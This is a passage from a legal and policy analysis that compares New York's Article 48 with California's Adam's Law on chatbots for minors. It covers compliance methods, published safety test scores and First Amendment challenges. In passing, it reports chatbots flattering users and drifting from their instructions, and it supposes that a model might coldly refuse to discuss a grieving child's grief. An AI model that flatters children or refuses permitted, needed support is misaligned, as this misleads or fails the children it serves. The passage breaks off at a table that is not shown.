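In their reports on the signing, ABC News and Yanes quote no chatbot company on the new law. OpenAI had publicly supported California's law, however, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI has an interest in rules that let teenagers keep using ChatGPT, and it already had some of the protections that California would require.

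The two laws also came about differently. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project praised New York's bill in June because lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates had written it, "not … the industry it regulates". Buffy Wicks, who co-wrote California's law, said they had "negotiated for months with stakeholders", according to the California State Senate.

### How California arrived at a different law

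California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a companion chatbot bill, AB 1064, in 2025. In his veto message, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said he didn't want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He promised to work on a new bill that built on SB 243, the state's first companion chatbot law.

The result was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law in memory of Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

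Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in a law firm commentary titled *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. New York's definition is still broader because it doesn't require that a system be able to meet social needs. A tutor that discusses only algebra in a flat, mechanical style probably falls under Article 48 but not Adam's Law.

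### Assessments, audits and parental controls

From July 1, 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot in California must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version. It must record how it tested for harm and what it did about the risks it found. It must also publish a child safety policy.

An independent auditor must then check the company's compliance. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before release for a chatbot that comes out later, and then every two years. The public sees only a summary. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, which probably include most companion-app startups, don't need an audit until 2032.

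The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. The company must turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. These defaults stay in place if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's.

The company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", and giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

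This mixture makes sense technically. A company can reliably switch off notifications or end a session after an hour, so California has firm rules for both. A company can't guarantee what a language model will write, so California judges its efforts to control the replies. New York flatly prohibits both memory systems, which a company can turn off, and flattery, which it can only make less common.

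When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the enacted text lets the company choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher overstates this requirement in writing that the company must alert parents. A separate provision requires the company to tell a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously harmed himself or died "based on" conversations with the chatbot.

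A notice to parents might help a family whose child confides suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot, and Article 48 doesn't require one.

California's rules for children may be weaker in the first half of 2027 than they were in 2026. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, such as a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it seems to take effect on January 1, six months before most of the replacement rules. SB 243's suicide protocol remains in force during the gap, and companies probably won't remove protections they will soon have to restore.

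### The two laws compared

| Point | Article 48, New York | Adam's Law, California |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Forbidden | Reasonable measures against disproportionate praise |
| Posing as human or emotional | Forbidden | Reasonable measures |
| Personal opinions | Forbidden | No rule |
| Claiming to be a friend | Forbidden | No general rule |
| Romance | Forbidden | Reasonable measures |
| Memory | Personal details unusable after twelve hours or in a new session | Off until a parent turns it on, with exceptions |
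| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes them |
| Encouraging harm to others | No specific rule | Reasonable measures |
| Risk assessment before release | None | Required |
| Independent audits | None | Required for large companies |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general, other public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child: $5,000 for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
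| Main starting date | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |

The two states' memory rules differ most in cases like the peanut allergy. New York's rule as written forbids a chatbot from giving a warning based on what the child said the day before. California's definition of persistent memory excludes "information necessary to ensure the child’s safety", so the warning is lawful there even with memory switched off. The definition also excludes information that enables user preferences, including in education, so a chatbot can probably keep using short sentences for a boy with dyslexia.

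California also gives older teenagers more freedom. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to a saved conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. Parents can block a child under 16 from the chatbot altogether. New York applies the same rules to minors of all ages, and parents can't relax them.

The age checks also differ. A California company must determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong explain that a company with an app will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age during account setup and passes on only an age bracket. Most adults therefore won't have to show each chatbot company a passport or their face. But the signal may be wrong if someone entered the wrong age during setup.

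The signal may not be available when someone uses a chatbot in a web browser. If it isn't, the company must use a method that meets the rules for a California social media law. The draft rules permit facial age estimates and government identification but not a user's own claim to be an adult. California is stricter than New York in one respect, because an adult who refuses a check gets the children's time limits as well as a restricted chatbot. The limits stay in place until the company knows he isn't a child.

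### One flattering reply under both laws

Suppose a 13-year-old girl shows an ordinary poem about her cat to a chatbot, and the company that runs it knows her age. The chatbot replies, "You're a genius. Nobody your age has ever written anything this good."

The reply is flattery by any ordinary definition, so in New York it falls under item (d), and careful training and testing are no defense. The company's best argument is that one isolated reply isn't a "design feature". If a court agreed, the attorney general would have to show that the chatbot tends to flatter. Either way, the girl's parents can't sue under Article 48.

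In California, the praise is plainly out of proportion to the poem, but a prosecutor would also have to show that the company failed to take reasonable measures. The company would probably be safe if it had tested for flattery before release, corrected what it found and watched for new problems. It would probably lose if its own tests had shown that the chatbot routinely called children geniuses and it released the chatbot anyway.

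The girl's parents could sue in California only if the company's violation had harmed her, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". A single compliment wouldn't meet that standard, but months of flattery that helped persuade her to stop eating might, though her parents would have to prove that the flattery contributed.

The penalties could differ widely. If 1,000 children in each state received one such reply, the maximum penalty in New York would be $25 million if every reply counted as a violation. In California it would be $5 million for one negligent violation affecting all of them, or $15 million for an intentional one. There could also be no penalty in either state. The outcome in New York depends on what "design feature" means, which a court could settle for every company at once, while prosecutors in California would have to investigate what each company did.

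OpenAI's accidentally sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows why California's approach might work better against flattery. California would require a company to assess the risks to children before releasing a substantial change like that, which could catch the problem before any child used the new version. New York would punish the flattery afterward. The threat of a large penalty might lead a company to do the same assessment, but Article 48 doesn't require it.

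One weakness of California's approach is its use of the word "reasonable". If most companies tolerate a good deal of flattery because users like it, a court might accept that as normal practice, whereas New York's rule doesn't depend on what other companies do. Another weakness of California's approach is that an audit can confirm that a company followed its policies without showing that children received honest replies.

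### Among a dozen states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues compared them before either Adam's Law or Article 48 was in place, and found that all twelve required companies to tell users they were talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Only New York and Rhode Island lacked stricter rules for minors. Article 48 moves New York from the most lenient group to one of the strictest.

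| Law | Chatbots covered | Special rules for minors | Age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Those that simulate a relationship | None | None |
| New York, Article 48 | Generative chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive replies | Twelve banned features | Needed before a company offers those features |
| California, Adam's Law | Those able to meet social needs | Defaults, reasonable measures, assessments and audits | Required, unless everyone gets the children's protections |
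| Colorado | Any that simulate human conversation | Mostly reasonable measures | Companies must estimate age |
| Connecticut | Any that simulate human conversation | Ban on chatbots foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions | No general duty |
| Georgia | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | Mostly reasonable measures | Companies must estimate age where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
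| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any that simulate human conversation | Mostly reasonable measures | No general duty |
| Hawaii, Oregon, Washington | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | Mostly reasonable measures | No general duty |
| Rhode Island | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | None | None |

Connecticut's law is the closest to New York's. It bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe the law's list of these interactions as broader than the lists in the other laws they compared. Since almost any language model is capable of a bad reply, a strict reading could keep minors off many chatbots. The word "foreseeable," which Article 48 lacks, gives companies some room to defend themselves under Connecticut's law.

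Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's draft rules would accept largely the same methods of estimating age as California's, so one system may satisfy both states. That system might still fail in New York, where the Article 45 rules limit how many minors a system may misclassify as adults and require a yearly certificate.

Steyer's claim that New York's law is "the strongest" holds by some measures but not others. The law bans more kinds of ordinary chatbot behavior than California's Adam's Law and gives companies fewer defenses. But Adam's Law involves parents and requires outside audits, and California legislators called their bill the "most comprehensive" in the country. It also lets injured families sue, which makes it more useful to a family whose child has already been harmed.

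Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that either approach could become a model for other states when legislatures reconvene in 2027, ABC News reports. Legislators who choose between the two then will have to do so before California's first audits are due.

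## What companies must change in their products

Before Hochul signed the law, some of the best-known chatbot companies had limited what teenagers could do with their products. Their rules cover much of Article 48's list, but they are weakest on flattery, opinions and memory, the areas where the law is strictest.

### Limits already in place

OpenAI began moving teenagers into a separate mode of ChatGPT on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter this mode automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18. Under OpenAI's rules for the mode, ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk, should not foster emotional dependence, and should never suggest that it is conscious or can feel. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts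 in some high-risk situations. OpenAI had earlier told its models to take extra care when a teenager asks them to keep unsafe behavior secret.

These rules address much of items (a), (b), (g), (i), (j) and (l). The August announcement mentions no limit on personal opinions (c), flattery (d) or the use of old personal details (f). OpenAI may restrict some of these elsewhere, but it would have to remove all three for New York.

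Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Article 48 doesn't ban warmth, but this setting may work against the rules because a model told to be more enthusiastic will probably praise more too. Removing the setting for minors in New York would be an easy first step.

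Torney and Radesky wrote their article, published by Common Sense Media's institute, before the group had tested the new mode. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October the group called the mode an unacceptable risk and found failures in five key areas. The group helped write New York's law but has also worked with OpenAI. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) describes another test, which used four parent accounts linked to ChatGPT. Two of them got no alert when the testers steered the chats toward dangerous topics, though four accounts are too few to give a failure rate.

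Meta first tried to make its AI characters safer for teenagers and then withdrew them. In August 2025 it said it was retraining the characters not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. In October it announced that parents would be able to block the characters, and said teenagers could use only those focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to all existing characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to an update to Mosseri and Wang's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). The pause also applies to people who say they are adults but who Meta suspects are teenagers.

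Meta's general-purpose assistant remained available to minors. Its replies are meant to be suitable for a film for viewers aged 13 and over. This standard helps with items (i) and (l) but hardly at all with the rest, because such films can show characters flattering each other, falling in love and begging each other not to leave.

Character.AI went further with its main product. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, and until then limit them to two hours a day and gradually less (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one replacement, Stories, which lets the user choose how a plot develops. This format may avoid item (a), because the program narrates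 human characters instead of posing as one. If users only pick from a menu, Stories may also lack the natural language interface that the law's definition requires.

Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It planned to auction its assets on December 1, including chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, over the objections of 42 attorneys general. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that a proposed $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Item (f) would not prevent such a sale, because it limits only what a chatbot uses in conversation, and closing a service to children does not protect the private information they have already shared with it.

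All of these product changes came before the signing, and none of the companies' announcements described here mentions New York's law.

### Instructions and further training

The quickest way to change a chatbot is to rewrite its system prompt. A company could tell the model not to give opinions, claim feelings or praise work more than it deserves. Instructions can address every item about what a chatbot says, namely (a) to (e), (g) and (i) to (l). A business that licenses someone else's model, like the sportswear brand behind Coach, may have few other ways to change its chatbot.

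A model follows instructions less reliably than ordinary software does. It still tends toward habits learned in training, and a long emotional conversation can make it drift from the character the prompt describes, as happened with the simulated user of Llama 3.3. A teenager can also ask it to pretend the rules don't apply. Instructions are weakest for item (f), because telling a model to ignore yesterday's conversation leaves that conversation in the text it reads, and a court might regard that as "use".

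Developers can change the model itself through further training, in which they reward replies to young users that follow the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes building the company's rules for under-18s into this training. The model then applies those rules when a user is known or predicted to be a minor, so the same model can respond differently to a 15-year-old and an adult.

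Training can cover the same items as instructions and is probably more reliable, since the research on character training found it more effective than a system prompt. But it only makes forbidden replies less likely. Flattery may be particularly hard to remove, because the small open models studied earlier showed most of their flattery even before they were trained on people's preferences. A company would have to correct the example conversations as well as the ratings, and test again after each update, or risk repeating OpenAI's accident with GPT-4o.

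If developers penalize every affectionate sentence, the model may answer a grieving child coldly or refuse to discuss her grief, even though the law allows it to respond to feelings she has raised.

### Filters and memory

A filter is a second program that reads a reply and blocks it or sends it back for rewriting. It works best when the violation is clear from the wording, as with sexual content under item (l), tips for hiding an eating disorder under (i), or "I'm your boyfriend" under (b).

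Other items depend on context. To decide whether "This is a strong essay" is flattery, a filter would have to evaluate the essay. For item (e), it would have to check whether the child had mentioned her feelings first. A company can give the filter the whole conversation, but this makes it slower and more expensive. The filter can also block a reply that a child needs, such as one that mentions suicide to offer a crisis line.

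The timing of the filter also matters because chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still generating it. Checking the full reply before displaying it makes the user wait, but if the text appears before the check is finished, the filter may delete a sentence that the child has already read.

Memory is the easiest feature to control, because the product around the model supplies it. A company can stop adding old conversations and profiles to the model's input. This satisfies the part of item (f) about previous sessions, and might reduce flattery a little, since stored profiles made the models in Meta's study more agreeable. The company would also need a timer that ends a session, or removes old personal details from it, after twelve hours.

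Switching off every restricted feature could remove a protection. The GPT-6 Astra card describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations so that the model can recognize a danger no single message reveals. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence. As written, item (f) would probably require OpenAI to disable this safeguard for New York minors, including suicidal teenagers, unless the company could show that it belongs to its Article 47 crisis protocol.

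A separate version for minors combines these methods without applying them to adults. Creating a separate version doesn't itself block forbidden replies, and it depends on sorting users correctly by age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, and that the company acknowledges its automated systems make mistakes. Article 48 requires the restricted version to be the default for anyone whose age hasn't been checked, so logged-out teenagers would get it too.

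### How often current models fail

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August models for ChatGPT, includes the company's first published tests of how its models behave toward users under 18. In the table, a score of 100% would mean that the model always met OpenAI's standards for teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller counterpart replaced GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Closest item in Article 48 |
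|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | (i) |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | (l) |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | (b), (j) |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | None |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | (i), in part |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | (i) |

OpenAI chose difficult, sometimes adversarial, cases for these tests and warns that the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The report also says the differences from earlier models are not statistically significant, which is odd given a 17-point gain on eating disorders, though the test may have been small. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories.

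The August report also covers tests of long conversations, in which simulated users of no particular age tried to draw out bad replies. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules in 98.1% of its messages about mental health, 96.1% of those testing emotional reliance and 90.1% of those about self-harm. The June model had scored 96.7% on self-harm, and OpenAI calls the decline statistically significant. The company saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

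These scores are per message, while the law applies to what happens "at any point" in an interaction. If 3.9% of messages failed on emotional reliance and the failures were independent, about a third of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. The real share is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, but it could still be much higher than 3.9%.

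Neither the August nor the September tests have an under-18 category for flattery, personal opinions or claims to be human. The tests also apply OpenAI's own standards, so a reply such as "I'm proud of you" could pass all six and still break New York's law. The published numbers are therefore most useful for the least disputed items. The bill doesn't define flattery, so a company that wanted to measure it would first have to choose a definition.

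### Illustration: one failure in 10,000 replies

Suppose a company has reduced forbidden replies to one in 10,000 and sends 20 replies a day to each of 50,000 minors in New York, or a million in total. This hypothetical rate is far better than any score in the table, but ordinary conversations are also much easier than OpenAI's tests.

The chatbot would still produce 100 forbidden replies a day. Each child would receive 7,300 replies a year, so if the failures occurred at random, about 52% of the children would get at least one forbidden reply in that time.

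Adding a filter that catches 90% of forbidden replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of permitted ones would let through 10 forbidden replies a day and reduce the share of children who see one in a year to about 7%. It would also block roughly 5,000 harmless replies a day, or about 56 for each forbidden reply it stops. Some of those harmless replies would be no loss, but others might contain a homework explanation or a crisis hotline number.

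Proving the original rate would also be hard. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, the company would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen replies and find no failures. If its checkers wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 1,000, they would report about 30 failures in that sample even if the chatbot had made none. None of the methods described here can eliminate forbidden replies.

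### Three ways to run the service

A company that stays in New York has three main options.

| Option | Cost to children | Cost to adults | Risk left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One restricted version for everyone in the state | They lose useful memory and opinions as well as flattery | They lose the same things, but needn't prove their age | Forbidden replies to anyone |
| A restricted version, with a full one for checked adults | The same, except for those who pass as adults | They take an age check or accept the restrictions | Forbidden replies to minors and unchecked adults |
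| Adults only, after a check | They lose the service entirely | They need a check even to ask for a recipe | Weak checks, and minors it learns about but keeps serving |

The first option suits a homework tutor, whose adult users would lose little. It would ruin a companion app, because adults who pay for a character that remembers their day and says it missed them would lose both features.

For a general-purpose assistant, the natural choice is to offer separate versions to adults and minors. OpenAI already sorts users by predicted age so that it can "treat adults like adults" (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). A company that does this has to maintain and test both versions, which is easier for OpenAI than for a startup. Adults wrongly classed as minors would get the restricted version.

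A company protects itself best by closing its service to minors. Its chatbot can then flatter, give opinions and remember, and the company isn't liable for a teenager who gets past a proper age check unless it learns her age. The law could therefore lead to the ban on minors that the Business Council warned of, even though the text doesn't require one. A 14-year-old shut out of a romance app would lose little, but the loss would be larger for one with no tutor at home, or for one of the many young people in RAND's survey who had told only a chatbot what was troubling them.

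Character.AI went bankrupt less than a year after it ended open-ended chat for minors, but it had also been fighting lawsuits over children's deaths. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to what the third option costs a business.

Whether a company keeps serving teenagers or turns them away may depend on how the attorney general reads "design feature". If she pursues only tendencies that a product reliably shows, a company with good tests can keep serving them. If she treats every stray reply as a violation, each conversation with a minor carries a legal risk that better engineering can reduce but not remove, and the companies with the least money for testing have the most reason to turn teenagers away.

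## Free speech and federal law: whether the statute can stand

No reported lawsuit had challenged Article 48 by early December 2026, so no judge had considered whether it is constitutional. Tech:NYC raised the First Amendment when Hochul signed the law. A week later, Brinsa wrote that a court might eventually hear the argument, but that companies shouldn't base product decisions on a case that may never come.

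The technology industry was already suing New York over related laws. On November 13, the trade group NetChoice challenged a law that requires platforms with potentially addictive features to show users state-approved warnings, according to CNA's *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'* (2026). The group's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), accuses the state of forcing websites to act as its "mouthpieces". A win for NetChoice in that case would threaten Article 47 more than Article 48, because Article 47 also makes companies display a notice. Ten days after filing that suit, NetChoice sued over the SAFE for Kids Act, whose age-checking methods Article 48 borrows.

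To block Article 48 before a trial, a company would have to show that it will probably win and that enforcement would meanwhile do harm that no later judgment could repair. It can't wait long to sue, because delay can cast doubt on that harm. In a ruling against Elon Musk's side, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes, the judge doubted that the harm was irreparable because the plaintiff had taken almost three months to sue. A company that challenges Article 48 in late January will have waited about as long since the law was signed.

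### Whether a chatbot's words are speech, and whose

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a free speech challenge has to rest on someone else's. The company can argue that the replies are its own speech, since it trained the model and wrote the model's instructions. Users can argue that they have a right to receive the replies, whoever the speaker is.

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should count. But she did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before she or an appeals court could decide whether the output was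 speech. Her ruling doesn't bind any court in New York.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a government with power over AI output could distort people's understanding of the past and present. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, replies that chatbots have much weaker protection because they are interactive services that respond to individual users, not "modern public squares." His description of chatbots is accurate, but it does little to support his conclusion, because the First Amendment protects a private letter as well as a speech in a park.

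The Supreme Court came closest to addressing the issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, but expressly left open whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses anything if it leaves such decisions to an AI tool.

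A California judge took up the open question in August 2026 and refused to block that state's law on addictive feeds. He held that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. New York could use the same reasoning to defend its restriction on flattery, since a chatbot that tells every user he is right reflects the user's views, not the company's. The reasoning fits the other restricted features less well, because a chatbot composes sentences while a feed arranges existing posts, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide in some detail what character their chatbots should have.

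Most courts will probably find that the First Amendment applies in some form, if only because users have a right to receive information. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and that the basic principles of free speech don't change with a new medium. It also held that minors have substantial speech rights and that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

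### Content or product design

Article 48's constitutionality depends largely on whether it regulates what a chatbot tells children or how a company builds it. A law is content-based if it singles out speech for its subject or message. Courts then usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws survive that test. If a law applies regardless of the message and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

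Article 48 refers to "design features", but that wording won't settle whether the law restricts speech. Arkansas's Act 901 similarly barred social media platforms from using any design or algorithm that might lead someone to suicide, drug purchases, an eating disorder or addiction to the platform. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked it in December 2025, finding that its provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) adds that he thought the act prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the state could legitimately ban. The ruling was preliminary, so it reflects how the judge expects the case to end and is not a final decision.

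Florida did better with a law that limits minors' access to platforms with certain "addictive" features, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In a preliminary ruling in November 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce the law while the case continued. The court agreed that the law probably implicates the First Amendment, but considered it content-neutral and likely to survive intermediate scrutiny. Goldman (2025) calls this a "rough ruling for free speech" in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*.

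These two cases suggest asking whether an official can apply a rule without considering what the content says. She can see that a video plays automatically without knowing what it is about, but she has to read a chatbot's reply to decide whether it flatters a child, gives an opinion or suggests that the chatbot has feelings. Most of Article 48's items are therefore closer to the Arkansas law than to the Florida one. The memory rule in item (f) is the main exception because it restricts where the chatbot's information comes from, though someone still has to decide whether that information is personal.

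The exemptions could also make the statute harder to defend. In February 2026, a federal judge in Virginia blocked a law that limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent agreed to more. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports that she found the law content-based because it left out sites for news, sports, entertainment, shopping and gaming. Article 48 exempts customer service and research bots only if they can't respond on other "topics", so a challenger could call the whole statute content-based. New York could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about whether signs advertised something on the premises or elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that a rule isn't content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. To rely on that case, New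 York would have to show that its exemptions depend on a bot's function and not on the subjects it discusses.

### Whether New York could pass strict scrutiny

*Brown* shows how demanding the test is. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors and relied on studies linking such games to aggression. The Court found that the studies showed a correlation but did not prove that the games caused minors to act aggressively. It also objected that California had not restricted other violent entertainment and that the law imposed the state's view of what parents ought to want.

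Each of those points has a counterpart in Article 48:

- The experiments on flattery tested adults, and no experiment has shown that a chatbot's opinions or memory harm minors.
- A film character can still beg a child not to leave, and a human tutor can still flatter her.
- Parents can't restore any of the features, even for a 17-year-old.

The state could argue that a film, unlike a chatbot, can't address a child by name or answer her. California made a similar argument about interactive games, and the Court rejected it, observing that good literature also draws the reader in. But a chatbot differs from a game because it can adapt an emotional appeal to what a particular child has confided, and she may believe it. Kim and colleagues' finding that stressed and lonely children preferred the friend-like chatbot supports this distinction. The study is more useful for defending items (a) and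 (b) than for defending the ban on opinions.

Challengers could also point to California's Adam's Law. If another state protects children with reasonable measures, parental controls and audits, New York must explain why it needs a flat ban. The state's best explanation would be that no one yet knows whether California's approach works, but under strict scrutiny the state carries the burden of proof, so uncertainty tends to help the challenger.

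### Age checks after *Paxton*

The age check needs separate analysis because it burdens adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that because a state may keep such material from children, it may also require proof of age, and that adults have no right to avoid the check.

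That reasoning supports an age check for item (l), on sexually explicit content. The Court did not decide whether a state can require one for speech that minors are entitled to receive, such as an opinion about a poem. Lower courts disagree about how far the decision extends. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, present the ruling as evidence that age checks are spreading well beyond pornography. The same month, a federal judge in Nebraska found that age verification and parental consent for social media probably violate the rights of users and companies, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). He let stand a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account.

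FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that states regulating chatbots are repeating the mistakes they made with social media, where courts blocked many of their laws. NetChoice calls laws like the SAFE for Kids Act "categorically unconstitutional", but the rulings from Florida, Ohio and California show that claim is too strong. Those rulings don't bind New York's federal courts, which follow the Second Circuit and the Supreme Court. There appears to be no ruling yet on a First Amendment challenge to any state's law on companion chatbots.

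Article 48 lets adults use a chatbot without proving their age, and they can still get the same facts and most of the same advice. New York can use this to defend the law, an argument Texas didn't need. But adults must prove their age to get the chatbot's opinions, and a court could easily see that as a burden on their right to receive lawful speech.

### Vague words and strict liability

A separate rule, based on due process, makes a law void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. Courts apply the rule more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden tend to say less. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, predicts that the bill's "vague and subjective definitions" would have this effect by discouraging AI products that benefit young people.

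In *Brown*, two of the justices who voted against California would have relied on vagueness alone, because they thought the law didn't define violent games clearly enough. In April 2026, a federal judge blocked Arkansas from enforcing its Act 900 against NetChoice's members. The act imposed strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on platforms for practices that cause addictive behavior in minors, and the judge found those provisions likely void for vagueness, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026).

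Article 48 shares that weakness. It doesn't define flattery or opinions, and a company can break it without meaning to. Even Act 901, which Judge Brooks blocked, applied only to features that companies knew could be harmful. A company that faces up to $25,000 for each violation has good reason to suppress any reply it is unsure about.

Not all of the loose-sounding language is vulnerable. For decades, New York courts have decided consumer fraud cases using words very similar to the bill's test for "deceptive as to minors," so companies can look up what those words mean. The attorney general could narrow other terms by regulation. Federal courts have to consider an enforcement agency's limiting interpretation, so a precise rule on flattery, adopted before anyone sues, would make the law easier to defend.

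### How New York could defend the law

The state's best defense is consumer protection. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or misleading advertising, and New York could argue that a chatbot that says it is lonely is deceiving a child to keep her using the product. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the justices distinguished such lies from false claims made to obtain money or other benefits. A subscription app's plea for a user to stay arguably falls in the second group.

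This defense works only for deception. The Business Council complained that the original bill imposed strict liability on "non-deceptive conduct", and that description still fits several items in the law. For example, a chatbot does not deceive anyone by giving a sincere-sounding view of an essay title if the app has already explained that the chatbot is a machine. The same is true of a character in a story if the child understands that it is fiction.

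New York could also argue that it regulates conduct, because a company that trains a model on users' approval, or builds a memory system to make them feel known, is designing a product, and the words are only how the product works. Judge Conway accepted part of this idea when she let Megan Garcia's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The argument is strong for memory and engagement tactics but weak for opinions and flattery, where the statute defines the defect by what the chatbot's words mean.

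Challengers to the memory rule would probably cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing, partly because the law targeted particular speakers and messages. Item (f) applies to every operator and every purpose, so it looks more like an ordinary privacy rule. But because it has no exception for helpful uses, such as the peanut warning, it also restricts a good deal of speech that protects children.

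### Which items are most exposed

A challenger would find it hard to defeat the whole law. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent two cases back because the lower courts hadn't weighed each law's lawful applications against its unlawful ones. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) describes how one of those cases is now heading for trial despite the judge's low opinion of the statute. Article 48 has many plainly lawful applications, such as keeping graphic sex scenes from 12-year-olds, so a company would do better to challenge individual items or the law's application to its own chatbot.

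The ratings in this table are estimates based on the rulings above.

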